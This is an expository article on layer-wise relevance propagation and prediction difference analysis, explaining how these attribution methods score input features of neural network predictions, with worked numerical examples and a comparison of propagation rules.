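# Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Prediction Difference Analysis: How They Work and How They Fare Against Ground Truth

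## Explaining one prediction by scoring its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and prediction difference analysis (PDA) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. Each takes one input and the model's output for it, and gives every feature of the input an attribution score, which expresses how much that feature counted for or against the prediction. The features are usually pixels in a photograph and words in a text, and in a medical record they might include age and blood pressure.

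Such scores are useful partly because a model can make correct predictions for bad reasons. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of tissue images with artefacts of image quality or sloppy labelling. The artefacts have nothing to do with the disease, but if they correlate with the diagnosis in a small dataset, a model can learn to rely on them. Checking which pixels influenced a prediction might expose this before anyone uses the model on patients.

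LRP divides the model's output among the input features by working backwards, layer by layer. PDA treats a feature as unknown, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. Both apply to several kinds of model, but most of the debate about them concerns neural networks, so a small network is a useful example.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, so a picture must first be converted into numbers. A small picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, has 30,000 inputs (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*).

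The network consists of layers of neurons, and a neuron is only a short calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. A popular choice for that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w and bias b, the neuron's output (its activation) is

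a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes them as detecting patterns in the data. Nobody specifies these patterns in advance. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples with known answers until the outputs fit those answers, and the hidden layers come to detect whatever patterns help with that. LRP and PDA are used after training and don't change the weights.

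Take a toy spam filter with two inputs: how often an email contains the word "free" and how often it contains the word "meeting". One email has "free" three times and "meeting" once. The hidden layer has two neurons, with weights made up for the purpose:

- Neuron A: (1 × 3) + (−2 × 1) + 1 = 2, and ReLU leaves the 2 alone.
- Neuron B: (−1 × 3) + (2 × 1) + 0 = −1, and ReLU turns it into 0.

The output layer computes one more weighted sum for each class, this time without ReLU:

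- Spam: (2 × 2) + (−1 × 0) − 1 = 3.
- Not spam: (0 × 2) + (2 × 0) + 0 = 0.

These raw class scores are called logits, which *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) defines as the numerical output of the network's final linear layer. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their sum. Here, the filter gives the email a spam probability of e³ / (e³ + e⁰), or about 95%.

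Logits and probabilities are different quantities. Hanada notes that adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 103 and 100 would also have produced 95%. The difference matters because LRP usually starts from the logit, with the softmax removed, whereas PDA in its original form compares probabilities.

Neuron A's calculation needs no explanation on its own, since "free" added 3, "meeting" subtracted 2 and the bias added 1. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study that applies LRP to how people walk, makes the same point about linear models in general, where each input contributes its weight times its value. Without ReLU, the whole toy filter would be just as easy to explain, because stacked weighted sums collapse into one. The spam logit would be 3 × "free" − 6 × "meeting" + 1 for any email.

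With ReLU, that formula no longer holds. It gives 4 for our email, but the real filter gives 3 because ReLU has switched neuron B off. For an email full of meetings, neuron B switches on, neuron A may switch off, and each word adds a different amount to the score. This nonlinearity makes extra layers worth having, but Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, also give it as the reason such classifiers are black boxes. Two neurons are easy to follow by hand, but networks in practical use can have millions.

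### Scores and heatmaps

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. This leaves out much of what people might mean by understanding a model. In a spam filter, for example, an attribution score for the word "free" applies only to one email, and the same word can get a different score in the next. The score also doesn't describe what the filter treats as a typical spam email, which other methods address.

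In both methods, a positive score marks evidence for the class in question and a negative score marks evidence against it. For an image, a heatmap shows the scores by colouring each pixel, commonly red for positive and blue for negative. For a text, the words can be coloured instead.

In a well-known example from *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) applied PDA to GoogLeNet, an image network, using a photograph it had correctly classified as a cockatoo. The bird's face came out red, as evidence for "cockatoo". Parts of its body came out blue, as evidence against, which is odd because the body is a cockatoo's too. The network's second choice was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the white body counted as evidence for the wolf. That is plausible, but the heatmap alone does not establish it.

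The example also shows that a heatmap is specific to a class as well as an image. A wolf heatmap of the same photograph would probably show a different pattern. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short account by the group that co-developed the method, says that users can compute an LRP heatmap for any prediction the model could have made, including one it did not make.

### Two questions about one output

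LRP explains an output by dividing it among the inputs. For the spam email, it starts with the logit of 3 and divides it between neurons A and B, then divides each neuron's share between the words "free" and "meeting". The main principle is that the total stays the same from layer to layer. Reading off neuron A's sum by eye was the one-layer version of this, and LRP extends it to networks too complex to read by eye.

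PDA instead scores a feature by how much the output would change if that feature were unknown. Making a feature unknown is difficult, so this example uses a crude substitute and sets the word count to zero. With "free" at zero, neuron A falls to 0 and neuron B rises to 2. The logits become −3 and 4, and the probability of spam drops from 95% to about 0.1%. With "meeting" at zero instead, the probability rises to 99.9%. Subtracting each new probability from the original gives "free" a score of about +0.95 and "meeting" a score of about −0.05.

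These two numbers add up to 0.90, but the sum is not the probability of spam and has no other useful meaning, because each number comes from a separate experiment in which the other word stayed in place. LRP's scores, by contrast, are meant to be shares of a total, so if one share grows, the rest must shrink.

LRP and PDA have both been called decomposition, which makes the difference between them hard to see. Bach and colleagues call their goal "pixel-wise decomposition", and the paper that introduced PDA presents it as decomposing a prediction into the contributions of individual attributes. But only LRP works backwards through the model's layers. PDA needs no access to the model's internals, because it only runs the model forward repeatedly, each time with a changed input.

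Which method someone can use depends on their access to the model. Samek and colleagues note that occlusion, a close relative of PDA that covers patches of an image and measures how the output changes, works even on a model available only through someone else's online server. LRP needs the weights and activations of every layer, and it works only on layered models for which someone has worked out how to divide the relevance. But LRP is faster. When Samek and colleagues timed it on two image networks, one explanation took about three times as long as one forward run. Removing the pixels of Hanada's small picture one at a time would take at least 10,000 runs.

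### Where the methods came from

PDA is the older method. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published it in 2008, in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, for any classifier that outputs probabilities, neural or not. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 for neural networks and an older type of image classifier built on counts of local image patterns. They defined LRP by a set of constraints on the scores and stated that more than one algorithm can meet them, so LRP has been a family of methods from the start. Zintgraf and colleagues built on the 2008 method to apply PDA to deep image networks in 2017. They mention LRP briefly as interesting work not so closely related to their own. Many other methods are related to PDA, and *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) brings 26 existing methods under one framework of removing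 features.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko distinguished model-level explanations, which describe how a particular model gets from its inputs to its prediction, from domain-level explanations, which describe how features actually relate to the outcome in the world. The distinction applies equally to LRP. LRP and prediction difference analysis both work at the model level, so if the model is wrong about the world, a correct explanation of it will reflect the model's error.

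Zintgraf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people, using equal numbers of each. It was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used PDA to produce heatmaps of the regions that counted as evidence for "HIV". Even if the heatmaps are perfectly accurate, they show what a classifier that gets about three scans in ten wrong was relying on, which may or may not be what the virus does to the brain. Zintgraf and colleagues claimed no medical validity for the heatmaps, but suggested that, in general, a better classifier's explanations can be assumed to come closer to the true difference between the classes.

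That seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but high accuracy is no guarantee. A classifier that relies on an artefact can be very accurate as long as every image comes from the same laboratory. A correct heatmap would then highlight the artefact, which is medically useless but a valuable warning about the model. Inferring causes takes a further step. Sarpong and Commey point out that attribution scores mostly reflect associations, and that reading them as causal effects requires assumptions, rarely stated, about how the data came about.

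The distinction matters most when someone wants to test an explanation method against a known right answer. If that answer comes from the data, the test measures the method and the network together. Suppose someone pastes a dog into a known corner of each picture, trains a network to detect dogs, and grades a method by how much of its score lands on the dog. If the score lands on the grass instead, the method may have failed, or the network may have relied on the grass, in which case a correct explanation gets a low grade. A method that simply outlined whatever object stands out would get full marks, regardless of what the network used. The test is therefore informative about the method only to the extent that there are independent grounds for thinking the network used the dog.

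The alternative is to build a model whose workings are known in advance, like the spam filter above. Samek and colleagues consider it generally impossible to collect true explanations for a deep network, since an expert would have to understand how the network decides in order to write them down. Building a known model avoids this problem, but the model is simpler than the networks people care about. Even then, some of the right scores are more certain than others. If the filter had a third input with all its weights at zero, a method that gave that input a large score would clearly be wrong. But the right score for "free" could be a share of the 3 or the 0.95 that is lost without it, depending on which of the two questions is being asked.

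## How LRP divides an output score backwards

To work out each feature's share of an output, LRP goes through the network twice. The forward pass makes an ordinary prediction and stores every neuron's activation. The backward pass starts with the output score and distributes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input features. The amount assigned to a neuron is its relevance, and a propagation rule is the formula that divides it among the neurons in the layer below.

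LRP usually starts from the logit rather than the probability, which can be large even when the sum it is computed from is zero. The sigmoid function, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, turns a sum of 0 into a probability of 0.5. Starting from that probability, LRP would have to divide a relevance of 0.5 in proportion to contributions that add up to zero.

The logit also has a drawback, because a neuron that raises every class's logit equally would get a share of it despite having no effect on the probabilities. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) correct for this by subtracting the average of a neuron's final-layer weights across all classes from each of those weights. In the spam filter, neuron A has weights of 2 for "spam" and 0 for "not spam", which become 1 and −1. The difference between them is still 2, so the probabilities stay the same.

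### Messages from one layer to the next

Suppose neuron k has relevance Rₖ, and neuron j in the layer below feeds it. In the forward pass, j contributed its activation times the connecting weight, aⱼwⱼₖ, to k's sum. The basic propagation rule, LRP-0, gives j the same fraction of k's relevance as j contributed to that sum:

R(j ← k) = (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Bach and colleagues call this amount a message. Most neurons feed several neurons above them and so receive several messages, which add up to their relevance:

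Rⱼ = Σₖ R(j ← k)

The same two steps then repeat one layer down, and so on to the inputs.

A network with two inputs and no biases is small enough to work through in full:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- y = 2h₁ − h₂

With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the forward pass gives h₁ = 3, h₂ = 3 and y = 6 − 3 = 3.

The output therefore starts with a relevance of 3. h₁ contributed 6 to the score and h₂ contributed −3, so h₁ gets 6/3 × 3 = 6 and h₂ gets −3/3 × 3 = −3. h₁ gets more than 3 because h₂ lowered the score, and h₂'s negative share brings the total back to 3.

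The hidden neurons then pass their relevance to the inputs:

- h₁ holds 6. Its sum was 2 from x₁ plus 1 from x₂, so it sends 4 to x₁ and 2 to x₂.
- h₂ holds −3. Its sum was 4 from x₁ minus 1 from x₂, so it sends 4/3 × (−3) = −4 to x₁ and −1/3 × (−3) = 1 to x₂.

Adding up the messages gives x₁ a score of 4 − 4 = 0 and x₂ a score of 2 + 1 = 3.

| Layer | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Output | y: 3 | 3 |
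| Hidden | h₁: 6, h₂: −3 | 3 |
| Input | x₁: 0, x₂: 3 | 3 |

The message from h₂ to x₂ is positive because x₂ reduced the activation of h₂, which lowered the output. More surprisingly, the score of x₁ is zero, even though x₁ was the larger input and fed both hidden neurons. This is because x₁ raised the output through h₁ by exactly as much as it lowered it through h₂.

### Conservation

Relevance adds up to 3 in every layer of this network. This constancy across layers is called conservation. It holds whenever each neuron's relevance equals both the sum of the messages it receives and the sum of the messages it sends, because all the relevance leaving one layer then arrives in the next. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction must also flow out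 of it.

Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the score according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. For the output neuron above, with contributions of 6 and −3, this rule would give h₁ six ninths of the score, or 2, and h₂ three ninths, or 1. The total is still 3, but h₂ now appears to support an output that it lowered. Bach and colleagues also want the signs to be meaningful, and they suggest that the larger of two positive contributions to a neuron with positive relevance should never receive the smaller message.

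### What the biases take

Most real networks have biases, and a bias adds to a neuron's sum without coming from any input. The usual solution is to treat it as one more contribution. The denominator in LRP-0 then becomes the neuron's full sum before ReLU,

zₖ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ

and the bias's share of the relevance goes no further. According to Bach and colleagues, the neurons below k receive Rₖ × (1 − bₖ/zₖ) in total. A bias with the same sign as the sum absorbs relevance, and one with the opposite sign injects some.

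Both happen in the spam filter. Its logit of 3 is the sum of 4 from neuron A and a bias of −1, so A gets a relevance of 4, which is more than the output's 3. Neuron A's own sum of 2 consists of 3 from "free", −2 from "meeting" and a bias of 1. Its relevance of 4 therefore splits into 6 for "free", −4 for "meeting" and 2 for the bias. The two words together get 2 of the original 3, and the two biases get the remaining 1.

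Leaving the bias out of the denominator would preserve the total relevance, but it can produce absurd scores. For example, a neuron with contributions of 2 and −1.9 and a bias of 3 has an activation of 3.1, almost all of it from the bias. If its relevance is also 3.1, the inputs get 2 and −1.9 with the bias in the denominator. Without it, they get 62 and −58.9, because LRP divides the 3.1 in proportion to contributions that add up to only 0.1.

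Bach and colleagues mention a milder remedy, which is to spread the bias's share over the inputs afterwards. Montavon and colleagues advise another for people who train their own network, which is to force its biases to be zero or negative. Without such a remedy, conservation in a network with biases is only approximate, so it's worth checking how far the sum of the input scores falls short of the logit before reading the scores as shares of it.

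### Contributions that nearly cancel

Large contributions of opposite sign are a problem even without a bias. Suppose a neuron receives 10 from one input and −9.9 from another, so that they sum to 0.1, and its relevance is also 0.1. LRP-0 sends back messages of 10 and −9.9. They add up to the right total, but each is about 100 times as large as the neuron's relevance. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that in very deep networks these large values can accumulate from layer to layer until they approach the limits of what a computer can represent.

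The LRP-ε rule adds a small positive number, the stabiliser ε, to the size of the denominator:

R(j ← k) = aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε × sign(zₖ)) × Rₖ

Here sign(zₖ) is 1 for a positive sum and −1 for a negative one, so ε always moves the denominator away from zero. With ε = 1, the messages of 10 and −9.9 shrink to about 0.91 and −0.90. A neuron with contributions of 6 and 4 has a sum of 10, and the same ε cuts its messages by only one eleventh. The rule therefore shrinks the messages from neurons whose inputs were weak or largely cancelled out, and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Samek, Arras and colleagues call this effect sparsification in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, because it drives the relevance of neurons with weak net contributions towards zero.

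The stabiliser ε also reduces the total relevance. In the two-input network, every neuron has a sum of 3, so with ε = 1 each passes on three quarters of its relevance. The total falls from 3 to 2.25 in the hidden layer and about 1.69 at the inputs, where x₁ still has 0 and x₂ has the rest. The proportions stay the same only because all the sums are equal. In a network with unequal sums, ε changes the pattern of the heatmap as well as its total. A very large ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

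The best size for ε has to be found by experiment. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) tried values of 0.01, 1 and 100 on 5,000 images from each of two large photograph collections, ImageNet and MIT Places. They replaced pixels with random colours, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, and measured how quickly the class score fell. A value of 1 did best on both collections. This is limited guidance for other networks, because ε is in the same units as the neurons' sums, so a value that is small in one network may be large in another. The test also favours heatmaps that predict what happens when pixels change, which is arguably closer to what PDA measures than to what LRP measures.

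### Pooling and normalisation layers

Convolutional layers, which most image networks use, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. They still compute weighted sums, so the rules above apply directly. Pooling layers shrink the grid of neurons by replacing each small patch with a single number. If that number is the average of the patch, it is a weighted sum with equal weights, so LRP-0 also works unchanged.

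Max pooling keeps only the largest activation in the patch, and researchers differ on how to divide the relevance among the neurons there. Bach and colleagues give it all to the neuron with the largest activation. For activations of 5, 4.9 and 0.1 and a relevance of 10, the neurons would get 10, 0 and 0. If the second activation rose from 4.9 to 5.1, the second neuron would get all 10 instead. Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations, which gives 5, 4.9 and 0.1, so that a small change in the picture causes only a small change in the heatmap. However, this gives some relevance to neurons whose activations were discarded by max pooling.

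Normalisation layers rescale activations. In batch normalisation, a common type, the rescaling is fixed after training, and practitioners usually merge it into the weights of a neighbouring layer before running LRP. Older local renormalisation layers divide a neuron's activation by a quantity that depends on its neighbours, so their output is not a weighted sum. Bach and colleagues passed relevance straight through these layers. Binder and colleagues used a linear approximation of the division instead, which did better in their pixel-replacement test than passing relevance straight through when ε was 0.01 or 1, but worse when ε was 100.

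### LRP-0 as gradient times input

The gradient of an output tells us, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. In the two-input network, both hidden neurons are active at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, so the output there simplifies to

y = 2(x₁ + x₂) − (2x₁ − x₂) = 3x₂

The gradient is 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Multiplying each by its input gives 0 × 2 = 0 and 3 × 1 = 3, which equal the LRP-0 scores.

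Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that the two always agree for ReLU networks, provided that the bias is in the denominator and ε is negligible. The proof is short. Write each active neuron's relevance as its activation times some factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. An active ReLU neuron's activation equals its sum, so aₖ = zₖ, and the message to neuron j becomes

R(j ← k) = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × aₖcₖ = aⱼwⱼₖcₖ

Adding up the messages from all the active neurons that j feeds gives Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, where

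cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ

Inactive neurons drop out because their activation is 0, so they receive no relevance and send none.

The formula for cⱼ is also the chain rule for gradients. The output's rate of change with respect to j is the sum, over the active neurons that j feeds, of the weight times the output's rate of change with respect to that neuron. At the output itself, the factor is y/y = 1, and so is the rate of change of y with respect to itself. The factors and the gradients therefore start out equal and follow the same formula down through the network. At the inputs this gives

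Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

The equivalence depends on the activation function. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) extends the proof to other functions and shows that LRP then replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For an active ReLU neuron, both are 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off just below 1, the two can differ greatly. At an input of 2, the slope is about 0.07 and the ratio about 0.48, so LRP passes on much more than the gradient would. Bach and colleagues presented LRP in 2015 as different from derivative-based methods, which remains true of the family as a whole but not of its simplest rule when used with ReLU, the most popular activation function.

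Multiplying the gradient by the input restricts the scores to features that are present in the input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) discusses sensitivity analysis, which uses only the size of the gradient. On a photograph of a scooter, sensitivity analysis highlights parts of the empty street, presumably because adding something scooter-like there would raise the score.

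The same multiplication always gives an input of exactly 0 a score of 0, however much the network depends on it. This can hide evidence that consists of something being absent. Bach and colleagues point out that part of the evidence for a handwritten "1" is that it lacks the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a "7". If the blank background is 0, LRP-0 gives those pixels no relevance. In one of their experiments the background was non-zero, but only because they had shifted the pixel values to average zero. The heatmap therefore depends partly on how the picture was converted to numbers, although special rules for the input layer can change this.

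### The cost of an explanation

An LRP explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, however many input features there are. Montavon and colleagues break the backward step for one layer into four operations. For LRP-0, they compute the sums z, divide each neuron's relevance by its sum, send the results back through the weights, and multiply by the stored activations. Software already sends numbers back through the weights to compute gradients during training, so LRP can reuse the same fast routines. On a ReLU network, LRP-0 doesn't need the divisions, because one gradient calculation and a multiplication give the same scores.

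In the speed comparison mentioned earlier, Samek and colleagues obtained about 204 explanations per second with LRP and 2.4 with occlusion on VGG-16, an image network with 16 layers of weights. LRP needs another backward pass to explain a second class for the same picture, but it can reuse the stored activations.

### Noise in deep networks

Because LRP-0 equals gradient times input, it also has the gradient's weaknesses. The most serious is that the gradient of a ReLU network changes abruptly whenever a neuron switches on or off. The two-input network already shows this. Keep x₂ at 1 and compare two nearly identical values of x₁:

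- At x₁ = 0.51, both hidden neurons are active. The output is 3.00, and the scores are 0 for x₁ and 3 for x₂.
- At x₁ = 0.49, h₂ is off. The output is 2.98, and the scores are 0.98 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

The output has hardly moved, but x₁ has gone from no credit at all to about a third of the total.

A deep network has many such switching points, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with depth. Researchers have observed that the gradient of a deep network can locally resemble white noise, an effect known as shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues fed VGG-16 consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and found that the gradient for "barbell" changed much more quickly than the prediction itself. When Montavon and colleagues slid a handwritten "2" across the input of a smaller network, the output varied relatively little, but the scores from gradient times input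 varied strongly. A heatmap with this problem still satisfies conservation, so checking the sum of its scores would not reveal it.

Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network on artificial DNA sequences, in which positive examples contained two particular patterns and negative examples contained only one of them. In a positive sequence that the network classified correctly, gradient times input missed one of the patterns, even though the label depended on both. By the equivalence above, LRP-0 would have missed the same one. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both. Their plot shows only one sequence and was meant to promote DeepLIFT, so it is weak evidence of how often gradient times input misses a relevant pattern.

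For these reasons, Samek and colleagues recommend in their chapter using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top layers of an image network. They found that LRP-ε works well in the fully connected layers near the top and in the uppermost convolutional layers. Further down, where many nonlinear layers are stacked, they use rules that favour positive contributions over negative ones.

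## Choosing the propagation rules and what the choice changes

Rules that give more weight to positive contributions reduce the cancellation that causes much of LRP-0's noise. Like LRP-0, they are designed to conserve relevance, but they can produce very different scores for the same prediction.

### The alpha-beta rule

The alpha-beta rule divides relevance among the positive and the negative contributions separately:

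R(j ← k) = (α × (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ − β × (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻) × Rₖ

Here (…)⁺ keeps a contribution if it is positive and replaces it with 0 otherwise, and (…)⁻ does the same for negative contributions. The neurons that excited k share α times its relevance, and the neurons that inhibited it share −β times its relevance. The total relevance stays the same if α − β = 1, with β ≥ 0. Some papers write β with the opposite sign, so the condition becomes α + β = 1.

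The two common settings are α = 1 with β = 0, which ignores inhibition, and α = 2 with β = 1. Both keep the messages small when contributions nearly cancel. The neuron in the earlier example, with contributions of 10 and −9.9 and a relevance of 0.1, sends back 0.1 and 0 with α = 1, and 0.2 and −0.1 with α = 2.

Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 worked well on the image network CaffeNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. They suggest starting with α = 1 and switching to α = 2 if the heatmap is too diffuse or if evidence against the class matters.

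In the two-input network from the previous section, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, LRP-0 gave x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 3. With α = 1, the output's entire relevance of 3 goes to h₁, because h₂ lowered the output. h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so x₁'s score rises from 0 to 2 and x₂'s falls from 3 to 1.

With α = 2, h₁ gets a relevance of 6, but none of its inputs inhibited it, so there is nothing to subtract and it sends back 12. The inputs end up with 2 and 7, which add up to 9 instead of 3. The rule conserves relevance only if every neuron has contributions of both signs. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) point out in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that the literature leaves this condition implicit. They fix the problem by dividing the relevance normally among whichever contributions exist. In the example, this gives the inputs −2 and 5, which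 add up to 3.

The setting α = 1 has the opposite weakness, because a neuron with only negative contributions cannot pass on its relevance. This matters in networks whose hidden values can be negative. Gibaru and Nyiri found that in one such network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the rule lost 45% of the output for the median photograph.

### The gamma rule

The gamma rule keeps all the contributions in one sum but enlarges the positive ones. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, write it in a form equivalent to

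R(j ← k) = (aⱼwⱼₖ + γ(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺) / Σᵢ (aᵢwᵢₖ + γ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺) × Rₖ

With γ = 0, the rule is LRP-0. As γ grows, negative contributions matter less, and the rule approaches alpha-beta with α = 1.

With γ = 1, positive contributions count double. In the example network, h₁ contributed 6 to the output and h₂ contributed −3. These now count as 12 and −3, so h₁ gets 12/9 × 3 = 4 and h₂ gets −1. The same calculation one layer down gives x₁ about 2.67 from h₁ and −1.14 from h₂, and x₂ about 1.33 from h₁ and 0.14 from h₂.

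| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 3 |
| Gamma, γ = 10 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, repaired | −2 | 5 | 3 |

Depending on the rule, x₁ comes out as irrelevant, about as important as x₂, twice as important, or evidence against the output. Every row conserves the total, so we can't use conservation to decide which one is right.

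Stability is one reason to prefer some rows over others. When x₁ fell from 0.51 to 0.49 in the earlier example, its LRP-0 score jumped from 0 to 0.98. Its score moved only from 1.01 to 0.98 with α = 1, and from about 1.00 to 0.98 with γ = 1. Gibaru and Nyiri observed the same contrast in VGG-16 when they added imperceptible noise to 40 photographs. The median change was 1.5% for the LRP-0 heatmap and 0.06% for the α = 1 heatmap.

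But a stable score can still be wrong. Montavon and colleagues built a small ReLU network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. For inputs of 1 and 0.99, LRP-0 gives the whole output of 1 to the first input, and all the credit switches to the second if it becomes larger. With α = 1, each input gets about half. Montavon and colleagues count the smooth transition as an advantage, but one could object that giving the smaller number half the credit obscures the fact that it had no effect on the output.

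### A rule for pixels

The input layer needs separate treatment, because pixels differ from the activations that ReLU produces. Pixel values have a lowest and a highest possible value, and after preprocessing they are often negative. For a pixel i with value xᵢ between lᵢ and hᵢ, where lᵢ is at most 0 and hᵢ at least 0, Montavon and colleagues give the rule

R(i ← j) = (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ

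If the weight is positive, the numerator equals the weight times xᵢ − lᵢ, the pixel's distance above its minimum. If the weight is negative, the numerator equals the weight's absolute value times hᵢ − xᵢ, the pixel's distance below its maximum. In both cases, the rule compares the pixel with the value in its range that would make the neuron's input lowest.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for pixel A and −1 for pixel B, and pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A is white and B is black. LRP-0 gives all the relevance to A, since B contributed −1 × 0 = 0. The pixel rule gives each pixel half, because a white B would have cancelled A. The pixel rule can therefore assign relevance to the blank space above a handwritten "1", which LRP-0 can't do when the background is 0.

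For inputs with unbounded values, Montavon and colleagues list a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, wᵢⱼ², without using the input values. The flat rule, another option for the lowest layers, divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules so far may look like a collection of tricks. Deep Taylor decomposition is an attempt to derive them from one principle.

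A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there plus one term for each input, which is the slope for that input times the input's distance from the point. If the function is 0 at the chosen point, called a root point, only the input terms remain, and they can serve as the inputs' shares of the function's value. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this to one neuron at a time, expanding the neuron's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below.

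Take h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) on its own, with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a relevance equal to its activation of 3. Many pairs of inputs bring 2x₁ − x₂ down to 0, and each gives a different division of the 3:

| Root point (x₁, x₂) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | −1 | LRP-0 |
| (0.29, 0.57) | 3.43 | −0.43 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | 3 | 0 | Alpha-beta, α = 1 |
| (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 | 0.6 | Squared weights |

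At (0.5, 1), for example, only x₁ has moved, by 1.5. The slope for x₁ is 2, so its share is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Montavon and colleagues find this root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights, which always leads to the α = 1 rule. They prefer this root because the scores are never negative and it never requires a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron couldn't produce. The rule for pixels comes from a similar search restricted to the permitted pixel values.

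Part of this derivation is exact. An active ReLU neuron is a straight-line function of its inputs down to the root, so the expansion leaves nothing out. Two other steps are less secure:

- The biases must be zero or negative. With a positive bias, the neuron may stay active even after all the inputs with positive weights have shrunk to 0, and then the search finds no root.
- The relevance of a neuron must equal its activation times a positive constant. This holds at the output, but below it the "constant" depends on the activations. Montavon and colleagues argue that the dependence is weak because it passes through two nested sums.

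The argument about nested sums is plausible for wide layers, but it doesn't bound the error. In the example network, with α = 1, the ratio of h₁'s relevance to its activation is 1 at the original input and rises to 2 if x₁ falls to 0.5. Two hidden neurons are too few to dilute anything, so this example shows only that the approximation can fail, not that it fails in real networks.

Even where the approximation is good, the rule that deep Taylor decomposition produces depends on the choice of root point. Someone who wants negative scores, or who thinks an inhibiting input should receive a share of the relevance, can choose another root point and get a different rule.

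Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 proposal reaches a similar result by a different method. They start with a reference flow, which assigns each connection a number from the forward pass. They then look for the conserved flow of relevance whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference, as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. They prove that exactly one flow fits perfectly. That flow is LRP-0 if the reference consists of the signed contributions, and the α = 1 rule if it consists of the positive contributions alone. The alpha-beta rule corresponds to a weighted mixture.

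This describes the rules in the same terms, needs no near-constant factor and reveals the leaks in the alpha-beta rule. But every reference allows a perfect fit, so the optimisation can't favour one over another. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem selects no canonical reference and doesn't guarantee that the result is faithful to the network, and they turn to experiments for that.

### Using different rules in different layers

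Early work on LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Researchers later moved to composites, which use different rules in different layers, as Samek and colleagues recommend. A typical composite for an image network uses LRP-0, or LRP-ε with a small ε, in the fully connected layers near the output. It uses the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and the flat or pixel rule at the input.

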